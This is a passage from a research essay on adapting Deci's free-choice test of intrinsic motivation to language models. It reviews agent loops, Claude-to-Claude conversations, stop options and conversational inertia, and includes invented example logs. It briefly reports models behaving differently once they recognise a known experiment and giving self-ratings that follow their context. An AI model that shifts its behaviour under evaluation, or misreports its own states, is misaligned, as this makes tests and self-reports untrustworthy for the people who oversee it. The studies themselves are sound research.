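The remaining option is to tell a story in which the experimenter leaves. The prompt might describe a researcher who excuses herself, points to some magazines and closes the door. This amounts to an instruction to continue the scene or play a part in it. The model might write that the participant reaches for the puzzle, or it might write in a single sentence that eight minutes pass and the researcher returns. Either way, the text describes what a character does with the time, and the model itself has had no free-choice period.

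The story may also resemble published accounts of the experiment closely enough for the model to reproduce their results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this problem with other classic experiments, including Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3 per cent of trials, or 39.2 per cent when Bose replaced the familiar line-judging task with an invented one. The behaviour of two Llama models hardly changed. The name may have hinted that the model should conform, rather than leading it to recall Asch's results, but either would spoil the measurement. Bose didn't run the free-choice test, so the size of the problem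 there is unknown.

All four methods give the model some instruction. The least intrusive arrangement is probably to send a single release message, after which the harness only feeds the model's own output back to it, with no planning template, menu or story. The system prompt would have to be equally bare.

### What to measure instead of minutes

A student has a fixed eight minutes, so spending longer on the puzzle leaves less time for the magazines. For a model, elapsed time mostly reflects the speed of the equipment. A server that generates 50 tokens a second produces 24,000 tokens in eight minutes, and one twice as fast produces 48,000, even if the model would make the same choices on both. Elapsed time also includes waiting for web pages to load.

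Tagliabue and Dung set the length of their sessions in clock time, and their results show the difficulty with this. In 20 minutes without costs or rewards, Opus 4 read about 11 letters on average and Sonnet 4, a faster model, read about 17. Sonnet 3.7 usually stopped exploring after 300 to 400 seconds and then kept repeating that it had finished, so they cut its sessions to ten minutes. If they had timed its waiting, the result would have depended largely on when they ended the session.

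Turns are a more natural unit, because each one gives the model a chance to switch activities or stop, but one turn may contain a single line and another a long essay. Counting tokens captures that difference but gives more weight to activities that involve a lot of writing. Tool calls show what a model did on its virtual computer, but they miss anything it does in plain text.

Suppose a model has been writing word puzzles, receives a release message, and has up to ten turns to do as it likes. This invented log shows what it does:

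| Turn | What the model does | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the web for news about a comet | 50 |
| 2 | Opens a news page | 50 |
| 3 | Writes a new word puzzle and its solution, without using a tool | 900 |
| 4 | Opens another news page | 50 |
| 5 | Uses the stop option | 50 |

The model spent one turn in five on puzzles, so its persistence is 20 per cent by turns. It is 82 per cent by tokens, because the puzzle accounts for 900 of the 1,100 tokens, and zero by tool calls. The turn and token measures differ because writing a puzzle takes many tokens and opening a news page takes few. The gap would shrink if the alternative took about as much writing as the puzzle, which is one reason to include a baseline activity of similar length and form.

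The first action after release is simpler to score. In the log it was a news search, so the model didn't persist at all by this measure. An experimenter can easily collect first actions from many short sessions, and they don't depend on how long the session lasts. But they don't show how long a model stays with an activity. When Tagliabue and Dung's models could explore freely, Opus 4 went first to the letters on its favoured topics in nine sessions out of ten, yet those letters made up only about 43 per cent of all the letters it read. The first action also comes closest to the finished task in the text, so any tendency to continue the earlier conversation is especially likely to affect it.

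A fixed budget of turns is the closest equivalent to the eight minutes. If the model spends T of its B available turns on the target activity, its persistence is T / B. Any turns left when the model stops count as time spent doing nothing, as a student's idle minutes would. In the log, this gives 1 / 10, or 10 per cent. Dividing T by the number of turns used would instead give 100 per cent to a model that wrote two puzzles and then stopped, even though it left eight turns unused.

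The experimenter also has to decide whether to tell the model its budget. A model that isn't told how many turns it has can't weigh one activity against another as a student with eight minutes can. But a stated number can act as an instruction. In trial runs, Tagliabue and Dung told Sonnet 3.7 how many of the 20 letters in a room it had read, and it finished every letter before moving on. When they told it there were 80 letters in total, it treated the number as an order to read them all. It seems safer to leave the budget out of the prompt and accept that the model's choice is less informed than a student's.

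Averages can mislead whichever unit the experimenter chooses. In the on-screen version of the human test, described in *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, about half the participants spent an average of 90 per cent of the free-choice period on word problems, and the rest averaged 11 per cent. The overall average was about 48 per cent, but few participants were close to it. A model's sessions might split in the same way, so the experimenter should report the full distribution.

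### Has anyone run the full test?

A search of research preprints found no study in which a language model worked on a target activity, was released from it, and then had a measured free-choice period. Tagliabue and Dung's models could choose among the rooms from the start, so they had no earlier activity to be released from.

Wang and colleagues came closest to Deci's test. They gave each of their 20 models 20 sessions of "free time", with the virtual computer, a tool for ending the session and a limit of ten turns. They counted turns and tool calls and recorded whether the model ended each session or reached the limit. The sessions show what models choose to do with free time, but the models had no earlier activity to persist at. Adding a target activity beforehand would bring the design much closer to Deci's.

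The results also show two problems that such an experiment would have to solve. First, more capable models used more turns per session (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) and more often reached the ten-turn limit without choosing to stop. The limit hides differences among the models that would continue longest, so a higher limit would help. Second, the number of turns may partly reflect skill with the tools, since some of the weaker models quit after getting confused. To address this, the experimenter could compare how long each model continues on two activities that need the same tools.

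## What do models do when they are given no task?

Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions are one of several experiments in which researchers gave models no task and recorded what they did. Others ran longer or had two copies of a model talk to each other. None measures persistence in Deci's sense, but they suggest what would compete with a target activity when a model is free to choose, and how much the harness determines how long a model continues any activity.

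### Eighteen runs in a loop

Szeider ran each of six models three times in his self-feeding harness, for ten cycles per run. A model could only message the human operator, save notes, and read its saved notes, which lasted throughout the run.

He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, which he calls "systematic production", the model set itself a project and worked through it. In four, "methodological self-inquiry", it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, "recursive conceptualization", it wrote philosophy about its own nature. The models differed in how far they kept to one pattern:

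| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One of the o3 runs looks a lot like persistence. The model first decided to build a knowledge base about ant colonies. By the fifth cycle it had written pseudocode for a route-finding algorithm in which simulated ants also mark the paths to avoid. It then analysed the algorithm mathematically and wrote a simulation, which it could not run. In the tenth cycle it was still checking the code for bugs.

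No one had assigned the topic of ant colonies, but the system prompt still included an instruction for "continuous exploration", so an agent that picked a subject and kept exploring it was complying with that instruction. The equivalent in Deci's experiment would be the experimenter staying in the room and asking the student to find something interesting to do.

The harness could also discourage persistence. It compared each of the agent's reflections with earlier ones and notified the agent when they were more than 70 per cent similar, with a stronger warning above 80 per cent. Szeider added this to encourage variety. The warnings were rare within ten cycles, but in a longer run they would discourage an agent from staying with one activity, which is the behaviour a free-choice test measures.

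The planning template alone probably doesn't explain o3's projects. Over a whole run, o3 averaged only about 500 characters of structured reflection and planning, compared with about 35,800 for Sonnet 4, yet all three of o3's runs were sustained projects. However, o3 could still plan elsewhere, since it received its full history at every cycle and wrote long notes to its memory store.

### How much the consistency shows

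Three runs per model is a small number, but the consistency is unlikely to be chance. Suppose that each run fell into a pattern at random, in the overall proportions of 7, 4 and 7 out of 18. The probability that a given model shows the same pattern three times is then

(7/18)³ + (4/18)³ + (7/18)³ ≈ 0.13,

and the probability that at least three of the six models do so is about 3 per cent. Three of them did.

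This calculation treats the runs as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, between 0 and 0.2. At such low values a model nearly always produces its most probable token, so three runs from the same prompt are more like repeats of one decision than three separate decisions. Runs can still diverge, as Grok 4 showed all three patterns at a temperature of 0. A small difference early in a run, such as the wording of an operator's reply, may have changed what the model did next.

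The sorting also involved judgement, because Szeider drew up the patterns from the same 18 runs that he then classified, and some runs could have fit a different pattern. He counted one Grok run, which built a simulation of emotions, as a project, although he notes its philosophical undertones. He counted one Sonnet run, which used creative writing to test whether skills transfer, as the model experimenting on itself. Another reader might classify a few such runs differently, which would change the totals but probably not the contrast between OpenAI's models and Opus 4.1.

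The operator is a more serious problem for reading these runs as free choice, because the runs were partly conversations with this person, who supplied some of their content. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 sent about eight messages per run, while o3 sent fewer than one on average. In one Gemini run, the model asked what it was for, and the operator answered that the aim was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom". That is a strong demand characteristic, since it tells the model that somebody is watching and hoping for something to emerge. In an Opus run, the operator objected to a comparison with Gödel's theorems in mathematical logic, and the model turned to scientific theories instead. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the model ended its run writing about how finitude creates meaning.

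Szeider also asked the models to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4's rating depended heavily on the text that came before the question. It gave itself 1 when its input contained its own history. When Szeider replaced this with histories that Sonnet 4 had written, so that Grok 4 was in effect rating itself as their author, its average rating was 9.3.

This matters for the safeguard that Ryan, Koestner and Deci proposed for people, which was to treat persistence as intrinsically motivated only when it rises with reported interest. Szeider asked about experience, not interest, but ratings of interest could follow the transcript in the same way. If a model's output has described its subject as fascinating for ten cycles, the model may give a high interest rating because those words are in its input. Persistence and reported interest would then rise together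 without either being evidence of intrinsic motivation.

### Two copies of Claude

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long document that reports its tests. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes conversations without a human, in which two copies of the model exchanged messages. The opening prompts were minimal, such as "You have complete freedom".

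In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each and found "consciousness" in every one, an average of 96 times per conversation. As the conversations went on, the copies thanked each other profusely and moved to poetry and spiritual language. By the thirtieth turn, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and the messages often contained Sanskrit or emoji, or were almost empty. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a state that conversations tend to settle into from different starting points. It reports that it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

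Because the copies could not leave, their staying on related themes for thirty turns in nearly every conversation is weak evidence of persistence. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, roughly a quarter of that length. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically reached a natural conclusion before the spiritual phase. That phase seems to have occurred because the copies had run out of things to discuss and could not stop.

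Another explanation is that offering the exit shortened the conversations, because mentioning a way to leave may have prompted some copies to leave. Anthropic's tests with 850 simulated users, in which Opus 4 could end any conversation, are some evidence that it did more than take the first chance to leave. It was most likely to leave before the seventh turn when the users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help violating someone's privacy, and least likely when they wanted help with code, legal advice or an explanation of a concept. This doesn't mean that Opus 4 found code interesting, because post-training teaches assistants to help with such requests and to turn down harmful ones.

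Opus 4's description of the conversations between its copies also differed from the copies' behavior. When Anthropic showed it the transcripts, it described the conversations as joyful, if it had experiences at all, and concluded that such interactions should continue. Copies that could leave, however, stopped after seven turns. The two results are compatible, since a person can enjoy a conversation and still end it. But a researcher who relied on the model's opinion would have expected the copies that could leave to talk for longer.

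Models also sometimes drifted into the spiritual phase while they still had an assigned task. Anthropic ran automated safety evaluations in which it gave models specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and about 13 per cent of these interactions reached that phase within 50 turns. In a free-choice test, this tendency could lower persistence at almost any activity if the conversation were long. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that a model had little interest in word puzzles in particular.

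### What changed in later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of Claude and published the comparison in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, each opening with a variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by the later models Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46 per cent), Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50 per cent), and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, most often discussed the conversation itself (50 per cent).

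The change is smaller than these figures suggest, at least for Mythos Preview. Its uncertainty was mostly about its own experience, and it typically opened by asking the other copy for an unrehearsed answer about what its experience was like. A researcher with broader categories could have counted many of these conversations as about consciousness. The models still talked largely about themselves and each other, but in different words.

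The endings changed more clearly. The spiritual state appeared in 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Most conversations by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 shrank to exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent ended in coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation. In one of these, the copies wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye, then kept exchanging emoji and goodbyes, each promising to let the other have the last word. Neither could keep the promise because the harness kept prompting them for another turn. A measure based on turns would give both copies the maximum score for persistence, although they had been trying to stop.

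Anthropic also found that these conversations lacked direction. Some began with a small task that the copies had invented, but this structure disappeared within a few turns. At least three differences could explain why Szeider's agents kept projects going for most of a run. He prompted them to explore, used a template that called for plans, and gave them a place to store notes. He also saw most of the projects in OpenAI's models, which Anthropic did not test.

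Opus 4.1 is more useful for comparison because it took part in both experiments. It wrote about its own nature in all three of Szeider's runs, and Anthropic lists consciousness as its most common topic in conversation with a copy, but the text developed very differently in the two settings. In the run that Szeider describes in detail, the model moved through a series of philosophical and scientific ideas and reached a conclusion. With a copy of itself, it used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation. The comparison is rough because these conversations had more turns than Szeider's ten cycles, but it suggests that the topic came from the model, while the harness had more influence on whether the model developed the topic or repeated itself.

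Claude's behaviour changed between generations under similar prompts, which also suggests that something in each model's training shaped it. Training could produce either an interest or a habit, so the change isn't evidence for one over the other. Anthropic leaves open whether the differences amount to personalities in a meaningful sense or only to trained habits of style.

Anthropic seems to have published no later results on these conversations. The 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) have no section on them. Their chapters on model welfare, the possibility that a model's interests matter morally, mostly cover interviews, choices between tasks and signs of emotion. Claude Opus 5 came out in July. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi says its welfare assessment followed a procedure similar to earlier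 ones and does not discuss conversations between copies.

Anthropic may still run the experiment. The February *System Card* for Opus 4.6 had no such section either, but that model's results appeared two months later in the comparison with Mythos Preview. These cards don't show whether the endless goodbyes persisted in Anthropic's newer models.

### A user who only writes "hi"

Another of Anthropic's tests kept a user in the conversation, but the user only sent the word "hi" repeatedly. In one-off trials of older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then answered with "[No response]", which is about as close as a chat model can come to doing nothing. Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number as the count of messages rose.

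Anthropic studied Mythos Preview's reactions more systematically. For about the first seven turns, the model remarked on the pattern. It then chose a project, such as a serial story or a newsletter, and developed it for 50 to 100 turns, often building towards a climax at a round number. In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

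The model wrote the story without being asked and continued it for dozens of turns, longer than any project in Szeider's runs. But every "hi" was a user message that called for a reply, and once the story was under way, the next chapter was an obvious one. The model also repeatedly tried to get the user to write something else, and often expressed enthusiasm for answering any other message. If those remarks are any guide, it would have dropped the story as soon as it had an alternative. The test didn't offer one, much like a free-choice experiment in a room that contains only puzzles.

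An anecdote about Opus 5 comes closer to free-choice persistence, because the model already had work under way. Shoshannah Tekofsky of the AI Village, a project that runs groups of AI agents over long periods, asked Opus 5 whether it would prefer a different goal. thezvi quotes her report that "what it really wanted was to get back to work". This is one observer's impression of what a model said, and nobody had told the model that its work was over. Others quoted by thezvi suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 5 heavily as a subagent, a model that does tasks for another model, and such training could produce the same eagerness.

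### What is missing for a free-choice test

These experiments had few of the parts that a free-choice test needs:

| Experiment | Earlier target activity | Baseline activity | Stop option | Withdrawn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider's agents | No | No | No | No |
| Two copies of Claude, 30 turns | No | No | No | No |
| Two copies of Opus 4 with an exit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview and repeated "hi" | No | No | No | No |
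| Free-time sessions (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |

None of these experiments withdraws a reward, so they cannot show an undermining effect and provide no equivalent of Deci's D. They also do not give the model a target activity beforehand, so they record what it starts when it is free, which may differ from what it would go back to. For example, a student who has never seen the Soma puzzle might pick up a magazine first, but the same student might return to the puzzle after half an hour of solving it.

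GPT-5 turned to projects in every run, and copies of Opus 4 turned to the topic of consciousness in almost every conversation, which is evidence of stable tendencies. But each model's weights were the same in every run, and the prompts were the same or nearly the same, so the behaviour would be stable whether it came from an interest in the activity, a habit left by training, or a prompt that suggests the same thing each time. More runs of the same kind would measure the tendencies more precisely but would not separate these causes.

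The most suggestive result is that copies of Opus 4 chose to stop after seven turns, but without a baseline activity we can't tell whether seven is long or short for two copies of a model in conversation. Anthropic could also have started pairs of copies on a dull subject, such as railway timetables, and let them leave whenever they liked. If those pairs had stopped after two turns, that would suggest that the subject of consciousness kept the other conversations going. Seven turns on timetables would instead suggest that two copies of Opus 4 simply take that long to finish a polite conversation.

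## When is persistence only the conversation carrying on?

Two copies of Opus 4 might exchange several messages about railway timetables even if nothing about the subject attracted them. Each message prompts a reply, and after a few exchanges the text is mostly about timetables, so the next reply probably will be too. Similarly, if a model keeps writing word puzzles when it no longer has to, the reason may be that the harness called it again, it had to write something, and its input was full of puzzles.

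This explanation doesn't require any interest in puzzles. It predicts that the model will persist for about as long at any activity that fills its input in the same way, even a dull one.

### A model that is called has to write

In an ordinary chat, a model has no good way to do nothing. It could end its turn without writing anything, but models rarely do this, probably because nearly all the conversations they learned from contain a reply to every message.

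Even waiting can produce a stream of text. In AI Digest's log of the AI Village, a Gemini agent had nothing to do until another agent, GPT-5, was ready, and it posted the same "waiting for GPT-5" message 11 times in 17 minutes. When Claude Opus 4.1 asked what it could do instead of waiting, the Gemini agent agreed that it was stuck in a loop and stopped. An observer counting messages would have recorded 11 turns of persistence, even though one remark was enough to end the activity.

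Finishing an activity doesn't end the session either, because the harness determines whether there is another turn. Szeider's harness called his agents again after every response, and an ordinary chat continues as long as the user sends messages. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) point out in *The LLM Has Left The Chat* that a model may say it wants to leave an abusive conversation and still have to answer the next message.

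Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes an Opus 4.6 agent in the AI Village describing this situation. "The hardest skill for an agent is stopping", the agent wrote, because it still had tools, tokens and time, and it was easiest to keep posting. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but this one matches how such harnesses work.

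When a model has no way to stop, the number of turns in a session is poor evidence of motivation. What the model does in those turns is better evidence, but its behavior also depends on the text already in its input.

### Why the next turn resembles the last

Models learn to predict text partly by copying patterns from their context, which is the text in their input. This usually works, since a document that has contained nine recipes is likely to contain a tenth, but it can also make a model repeat itself in a loop.

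The simplest case is a repeated sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), researchers repeated a sentence by hand in a model's context and measured the probability the model assigned to the next repetition. The probability rose as the repetitions accumulated. They found the same trend when a model fell into a loop in its own text, where the probability of one word they tracked, "located", rose almost continuously. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews research that explains this as a copying skill learned from training text, which often contains a lot of repetition. The paper itself argues that more than one mechanism sustains the loops.

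A model might repeat a word because it was already inclined to use it. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) rules this out for speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Both models they tested said the word more often the more times it had been inserted. Since neither model had shown a leaning towards "purple", the insertions must have caused the increase.

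Writing a new puzzle is different from repeating a word, so these results apply only partly to a free-choice test. Evidence about repeated choices is more relevant. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave models histories of 2 to 10 steps in a game where different actions earned different rewards. The models tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in the history, even when another action in it had earned a higher reward. Further training by reinforcement learning reduced this bias but did not remove it. A model that has written ten puzzles and chooses to write another may also be repeating its most frequent action, in which case the choice would reveal little about what it prefers.

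Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied the tendency in agents that take many turns to complete a task. They measured attention, which determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. While writing a reply, the models gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in their earlier replies, as if using those replies as a template. This happened even when the replies differed. As the context grew, the models' total attention to their own earlier replies rose steadily, while their attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

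Attention shows what material a model draws on, but not how much that material affects its choices. Wan and colleagues therefore also varied how much history the harness kept. With its full history, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 39 in a maze game. When the harness cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached twelve rounds, the score rose to 83. Its average score across eight environments rose from 54 to 69. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini also did better on average with the shorter history, although GPT-4o-mini did worse in two environments.

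These scores measure success, which a long history can also reduce in other ways, such as by burying useful information. Wan and colleagues also compared a model's actions in the same situation with a long and a short context, and report that the model imitated earlier actions more with the long one. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the effect may be weaker in the largest current models.

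The release message may not break the pattern, even though it tells the model that its instructions no longer apply. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models given new instructions partway through a conversation tended to hold on to their earlier reasoning, even where the new instructions had made it obsolete. GPT-4o rated most of the final answers as strongly following the previous response. A message such as "you may do as you like" is easier to ignore than a changed instruction, because it permits the model to continue with the puzzles.

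None of this proves that a model lacks interest in its activity. A model's output always depends on its context, so any interest would also have to act through the probabilities that the context produces. People also keep going through momentum, as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did when they finished a boring task for no extra pay. If the conversation is merely carrying on, persistence should depend on how much of the activity is in the context and how regular it is. If the model is interested in puzzles, persistence should also depend on whether the activity is a puzzle.

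### Drift and farewells

Long conversations can drift. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves or other models. When a model debated its copy, the conversation settled into behaviours that were characteristic of the model and largely independent of the topic. Different models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku tended to pull its partners towards its own style, which included commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

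Continuing the conversation can therefore lower persistence as well as raise it. In the first few turns after release, the puzzles in the context make more puzzles likely. Later, the model's own tendencies may make it drift towards the same behaviour whether it began with puzzles or with timetables. If so, a difference between two activities should be easiest to see before the drift begins, and a very long free-choice period would mostly measure the drift.

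When a conversation runs out of new things to say, it often settles into repeating a formula. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) passed text back and forth between two models, starting from a variety of sentences with no other instructions. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then continued the repetition. The experiment limited each output to 50 tokens, which often cut sentences short, and longer outputs might have repeated less.

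Farewells are a particularly clear case, because the speakers' own words indicate that the conversation should be over. In a sample conversation from *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin with curious questions, and their messages shrink to lines such as "In peaceful silence and deep recognition" and "Complete". One copy later thanks the other for an extraordinary journey. TechRadar's *ChatGPT saying goodbye to ChatGPT is the funniest thing I’ve seen* describes a video of the same thing happening in speech, with ChatGPT on both sides.

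When Anthropic had copies of Claude talk to each other, 66 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57 per cent of Opus 4.6's ended in the single-emoji exchanges described earlier. The copies could reach and prolong these exchanges without any wish to continue, because each message is a plausible continuation of the text. The usual answer to a goodbye is another goodbye, and after several emoji in a row the most likely next message is another emoji.

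In a free-choice test on puzzles, a model might write that it has finished and thank the user, then write another puzzle when the harness calls it again. Scoring only the activity in each turn would count that puzzle as persistence, so the scorer also needs to record any turn in which the model wrote that it was done.

### How many turns can carrying on produce?

A small tendency to continue at each turn can add up to a long session. Let p be the continuation rate, the probability that a model stays on its current activity for one more turn. Suppose the model spends its first free turn on the activity, p is the same at every turn, and the model does not return to the activity after leaving it.

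The probability that the model is still on the activity at turn 2 is p, at turn 3 it is p², and at turn k it is pᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of turns on the activity:

E = 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p).

The last step works because everything after the first term is p times the whole sum, so E = 1 + pE. If the harness ends the session after N turns, the sum stops at the Nth term and becomes

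E_N = (1 − pᴺ) / (1 − p).

Now suppose that a model has a continuation rate of 0.95 for word puzzles and 0.94 for filling in forms, which serves as the baseline activity. These rates are invented, but they show how the measure behaves:

| Turn limit | Puzzles (p = 0.95) | Form-filling (p = 0.94) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 turns | 16.7 turns | 3.3 turns |
| 30 turns | 15.7 turns | 14.1 turns | 1.6 turns |
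| 10 turns | 8.0 turns | 7.7 turns | 0.3 turns |

A model that writes puzzles for 20 turns on average, with nobody asking it to, also fills in forms for almost 17 turns, so the puzzle sessions alone don't show that it is devoted to puzzles. Only the difference of 3.3 turns could be due to anything about puzzles in particular, and an experimenter should report that difference.

The limit on turns cuts off the longest sessions, where the two activities differ most. With a limit of 30, about 23 per cent of the puzzle sessions and 17 per cent of the form-filling sessions would still be going at the last turn. With a limit of ten, as in Wang and colleagues' free-time sessions, the difference between the activities nearly disappears.

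An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by estimating p directly. The model either stays or leaves after each turn on the activity, so the experimenter divides the number of times it stayed by the total number of these decisions. A session that reaches the limit still contributes every decision made before that point. In the example, the model leaves puzzles after 5 per cent of turns and forms after 6 per cent, so it is a fifth more likely to leave the forms at any given turn, whatever the limit.

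A difference this small is still hard to detect. Session length varies so much under this model that, with 20 unlimited sessions of each activity, chance alone would typically move the difference in averages by five or six turns. Reducing that to one turn would take about 640 sessions of each, which is cheap compared with recruiting students. Anecdotes about single long sessions are therefore almost worthless as evidence of a preference.

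p is probably not constant either, since the experiments on repetition suggest that continuing makes further continuing more likely. Suppose that p is 0.80 after the first turn, 0.90 after the second, 0.95 after the third and 0.99 from then on. Nearly a third of sessions would end within three turns. The rest would last about 100 turns longer on average, and the overall average would be about 71. The model would have a 20% chance of stopping after the first turn, so its long sessions would mainly show how unlikely stopping becomes once the context is full of the activity.

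Reporting p separately for each turn would reveal such a pattern, but it would not prove that repetition caused it. If some sessions began with a high continuation rate and others with a low one, the low ones would end first, and the average rate among the remaining sessions would rise even if the rate within each session stayed the same. The experimenter could separate these causes by randomizing how many puzzles the model writes before its release. If repetition is the cause, the model should persist longer after writing more puzzles.

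Subtracting the baseline also depends on the two activities being equally easy to continue. Puzzles that all follow one template might be easier to continue than forms that each have a different layout, and any difference in persistence would then reflect the template. The baseline activity therefore has to match the target in length, regularity and difficulty.

### What happens when a model can leave

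A stop option lets a model stop writing, so adding one should show how much of the model's persistence came from having no way out. Ensign and colleagues studied such options in the most detail. They tried three: a tool that ends the conversation, a phrase the model can write to end it, and a question inserted into the conversation that asks whether the model wants to leave.

The realistic conversations came from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a site where people post their chats with ChatGPT. Three openly available models answered each user message in turn, with the earlier conversation in their context. They left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

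Much of that range came from the method. Answers to the inserted question depended on whether it listed leaving or continuing first, and Ensign and colleagues estimated that 22 per cent of the exits it produced were false positives. The models were also reading conversations in which another model had written the assistant's replies, which could raise the exit rate by up to four times, and the researchers could not fully explain why. After correcting for both problems, they estimated that models would leave between 0.06 and 7 per cent of real conversations.

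The effect of another model's replies means that text in the context affects leaving as well as staying. In a free-choice test, the experimenter should therefore let each model build up its own history of puzzles, because a history copied from another model could change how soon it stops.

The way a harness shortens the history can matter even more. Wan and colleagues gave agents difficult research questions and recorded how often they answered before running out of steps. When the harness periodically cleared the context and kept nothing, 29 per cent did. When it kept summaries of the earlier work instead, 64 per cent did, although their early answers were less often right. More agents may have chosen to stop because the summaries made the research look finished.

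Leaving an activity is more informative than staying. If a model were only continuing the pattern in its context, we would expect it to keep going rather than stop in the middle of a long run of puzzles. If it regularly leaves one activity sooner than another of the same form, something about the content is probably the reason. Anthropic found such a difference in simulated conversations, where Opus 4 left users who wanted harmful content much more readily than users who wanted help with code.

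A model may leave for reasons other than losing interest. Ensign and colleagues found that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out its mistake, saying that it no longer trusted itself to provide accurate information. A model that leaves a set of puzzles might have found them too hard. It might also have considered the activity complete, as the copies of Opus 4 apparently did when they brought their conversations to a natural close after about seven turns.

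Staying has many more possible explanations. The model may no longer be taking the stop option into account. Ensign and colleagues list this as a weakness of both the tool and the phrase, because the harness describes them only at the start, which is soon far back in a long context. Wan and colleagues' finding that attention to the system prompt falls as the context grows is consistent with this. The inserted question avoids this problem, but it interrupts the activity and suggests leaving each time. Most of Ensign and colleagues' experiments used conversations with no more than three user messages, so they provide little evidence about how stop options work over 30 turns or more.

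A model may also stay because its instructions discourage leaving. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the models may use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks them to. They must not use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A Claude model that stays in a tedious conversation is therefore following its instructions, and its staying is not evidence that it likes the conversation. A free-choice test needs a stop option that the model may use for any reason.

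Even an unrestricted option to stop may hold little appeal for a model. In another experiment on Opus 4, Anthropic repeatedly offered the model two tasks and told it to complete the one it preferred. Some of the tasks were ways of opting out, such as "Do nothing", and their average rating served as a neutral point. About 90 per cent of the harmless tasks rated above that point, and the model showed no consistent preference for one topic or type of task over another. If Opus 4 prefers almost any harmless task to stopping, it would probably choose form-filling over stopping too, so choosing puzzles over stopping would be very weak evidence that it is interested in puzzles.

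## Could persistence be a habit left by training?

If a model stays with puzzles longer than with equally repetitive forms, the mere continuation of the conversation can't explain the difference, but training could. Post-training probably rewards replies that finish the task, help the user and perhaps offer something more. The resulting habits remain when an experimenter tells the model that its work is over, and the model might write another puzzle because of them.

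Training can also make a model persist more at one activity than at another. A model trained far more on programming than on poetry might keep programming longer for that reason alone, even if the experimenter has matched the two activities for length and form.

### Three kinds of trained default

A model might persist at a task because of a completion habit, a tendency to finish whatever it has started. Training would produce this habit if complete answers scored higher than partial ones, which is likely for tasks such as programming, where half a program usually fails its tests. Developers publish few details of their scoring, so it is uncertain how strong the habit is in any particular model.

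A model may instead be guessing what the experimenter wants. Post-training favours replies that satisfy the user's wishes, including unstated ones. After ten puzzles, the message "you may do as you like" could look like a test of diligence, and a model trained to please would write an eleventh.

The third possibility is that the model persists because its persona has stock interests. Post-training gives an assistant a character as well as skills. At various stages of training, for example, Anthropic uses a document called Claude's constitution, which describes the values it wants the model to have. If the resulting character is curious and fond of puzzles, the model may write more of them because that fits the character.

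These explanations make different predictions when the experimenter changes the situation:

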